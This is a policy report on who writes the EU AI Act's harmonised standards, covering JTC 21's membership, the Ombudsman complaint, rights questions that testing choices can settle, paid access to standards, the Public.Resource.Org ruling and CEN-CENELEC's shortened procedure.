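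JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 146 of 195 eligible people answered, and the committee cannot guarantee that they were representative. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' figure, but both could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Without the consultancies, the corporate share in the table is 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so neither count shows how many of them speak for large companies.

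National standards bodies cast the votes, so their committees matter at least as much. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described finding that people with the same line manager had supported the same point from seven countries.

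European law gives four organisations a right to take part in standard-setting on behalf of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU money but have no vote. They have no automatic seat at ISO and IEC, which produce much of the source material for European standards. The imbalance is probably greater there, though recent figures are lacking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, describes participation in AI standards as skewed and mentions civil society, small firms and the Global South.

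The standards bodies reply that experts join through national committees open to interested parties, and that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen, with experts from 35 countries. The representative of small firms chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission adds that the work needs people who know how to build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards.

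Even an open committee is hard to join without an employer who will pay for it. Members pay fees to their national body, usually cover their own travel, and need a lot of time. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the texts. ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, not just AI. A multinational can easily spend more than that on a few specialists.

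The membership's effect on what the standards require is harder to show. An expert active on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee, told the campaigners that industry lobbying often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The same expert said that large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The dispute delayed the standard by more than a year, but JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of using ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, so the outcome may reflect the Commission's influence more than the balance of the committee.

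### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was against the Commission for failing to make them more open. The group wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts;
- ensure that consultants name the clients they represent;
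- make minutes and working documents public;
- improve the balance between industry and other interests.

Six months earlier, the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked how this position fitted with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU Court of Justice referred to the Commission's detailed monitoring of harmonised standards.

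In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The reviewers found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission said it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

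The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that sell AI systems, depriving the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to ban people with commercial interests, but a weak one for keeping those interests private, since a consultant could disclose her clients and stay on the committee.

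The confidentiality rules are also narrower than the campaigners suggested. The campaigners quoted a code of conduct under which participants reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission supplied, applies this when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. Even so, one participant from a non-profit organisation believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. A separate policy keeps working documents within the standards bodies and their partners.

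The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

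The campaigners therefore lost on the question of maladministration but won some support for their main demand. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN or CENELEC.

### Whether a technical committee can settle questions of rights

European toy standards cover hazards such as how easily a toy catches fire. Engineers can agree on a flame, a distance and a time for the test, and almost everyone agrees that children should be protected from burns. The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and people disagree much more about how much unequal treatment is acceptable or when a risk to privacy is worth taking.

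*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, argued that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer these legal and political questions. One result, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025), is that fundamental rights and ethics end up in technical reports, because drafting rules discourage standards bodies from dealing with legal compliance and many people doubt these bodies' democratic legitimacy. SC 42's document on ethical and societal concerns is a technical report, so a company cannot breach it.

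According to ETUC, the draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets requirements that cover risks to fundamental rights and includes methods for deciding whether safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level. This addresses the complaint that rights appear only in optional texts, but it makes the complaint about legitimacy more serious, because an unelected committee is now writing requirements about rights.

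Defenders of the system reasonably answer that a standard can fix the procedure, such as how to test a product and what to record, while legislators and courts decide which results are lawful. In line with this, under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, tests should be reproducible and drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A law that contained every testing method would be very long, and Parliament would have to amend it whenever the methods improved.

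But a procedure can also contain a value judgement. In the last test of the invented job-ranking software, people with a career break just cleared the firm's minimum ratio of 80%. Suppose the firm now separates them by their reason for taking the break:

| Group | People | Shortlisted | Rate | Compared with people without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | – |
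| Any career break | 1,000 | 330 | 33% | 82.5% |
| Break to raise children | 800 | 280 | 35% | 87.5% |
| Break because of illness | 200 | 50 | 25% | 62.5% |

The software passes if the standard tells firms to test everyone with a career break as one group, and fails if it tells them to test people who were ill as a separate group. The committee's choice of groups would therefore decide whether the firm had to repair the software, even though the committee would not have chosen the 80% limit. This choice looks technical, and a person recovering from cancer is unlikely to be present when the committee makes it.

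One solution would be for standards to require results for every group that the law protects and leave the verdict to an authority. This would keep more of the decision with public bodies but give companies less of the certainty they want from a harmonised standard. The Commission's checklist also asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and drafters will struggle to be that precise without interpreting the law.

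After the committee has finished a standard, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object if the Commission does cite it. These checks work only if someone notices that a testing method hides a problem. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

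The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw go further and want the Commission to lead the work on politically contested subjects through common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. That would place the decisions with an institution that answers to Parliament. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

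### What the public can read

Most ISO and IEC standards are for sale. Lewis and colleagues explain that standards bodies use the income to organise committees and check the quality of texts. But IEEE gives away IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has openly published the full text of ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone can therefore check that human oversight has no control of its own in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, or read the exact wording of a transparency level in IEEE 7001.

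The requirements clause of ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, is in the paid part of the document. A patients' group that wanted to know what the clause requires of a hospital's supplier would have to buy the document, and copyright would prevent the group from posting the full text for others to check. ISO and IEC also sell their taxonomy of information for transparency.

People who cannot see a standard have to rely on summaries, which can be wrong. The law firm's summary of ISO/IEC 42005 mentioned earlier uses "must" for steps that the standard only recommends. Readers who cannot check the summary against the standard may believe that companies have a duty to consult vulnerable people, and so may see no need to campaign for one.

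Unfinished standards are even harder to discuss. The researchers who examined how the AI Act applies to agents could not quote the drafts because they were confidential. The public can comment once a draft reaches the enquiry stage, but by then the working group has agreed on most of the wording. To find out the status of a standard for the AI Act, people used to need access to committee meetings or had to piece it together from minutes. Smith built a free website that shows the status of each one. The site helps companies plan, but it cannot replace the drafts.

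IEEE 7001 has been free since 2022, but hardly anyone has published an assessment of a real product against it, so free access alone does not produce scrutiny. Free access does let critics quote the standard accurately and lets the people who wrote it respond.

### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice changed the legal position in Europe by ruling for two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, in Case C-588/21 P. The groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission had refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

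The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The rule of law requires free access to the law so that people can find out what rules apply to them and to others. This created a public interest in disclosure that overrode the commercial interests, so the Commission had to release the texts. The case concerned requests to the Commission, and the Court did not order standards bodies to put their catalogues online.

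Lewis and colleagues report that ISO and IEC responded with their own court action, Case T-631/24, which has made the future of paid standards uncertain. ISO and IEC will lose sales if the public can get the European editions of their standards for free. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO texts, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC texts.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. It does not yet cover the drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight, or the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited.

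The Commission also argued that the ruling does not cover minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' business. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on such documents. The public can therefore demand a finished standard after citation, but has no settled right to learn who proposed or opposed a clause.

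### How CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and send comments. The working group revises the text in response, and the national bodies then approve or reject it in a Formal Vote. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the delayed AI standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures. CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft without a Formal Vote if it passes its enquiry. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". Two weeks earlier, the boards had postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

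The reason was that the standards were late. They had been due by August 2025, and the main rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply a year later. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the difficulty of reaching consensus in such a large committee, and requests for standards on subjects with no established practice. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

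ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected, but does not name them or describe their arguments. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take their concerns into account. Smith also mentions heated debates about working methods and rules on participation. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the four organisations that represent small firms and societal interests, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

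The change to how comments are handled may matter more than the missing vote. When CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer organisation points out that a draft on human oversight never requires a test with real overseers. The working group would normally have to consider this before the final vote, but under the shortened procedure the draft could pass and be published unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, companies could rely on it until the next edition. Consumer groups and trade unions lose most from this, because they have no vote and comments are one of their few ways to influence the text.

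The draft that became EN 18286 was the first to test the new procedure. The working group agreed on it unanimously in October 2025. In the enquiry that closed in January 2026, too few national members voted for it, those members represented too small a share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC cannot skip the Formal Vote after a failed enquiry, so the project editor proposed a response to each comment and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss the disputed ones. Defenders of the shortcut can point out that it kept the enquiry, which stopped a draft that was not ready. The result also shows that national bodies can reject a text that a working group agreed on unanimously, which is a good reason to be careful about leaving six other drafts to an even smaller group.
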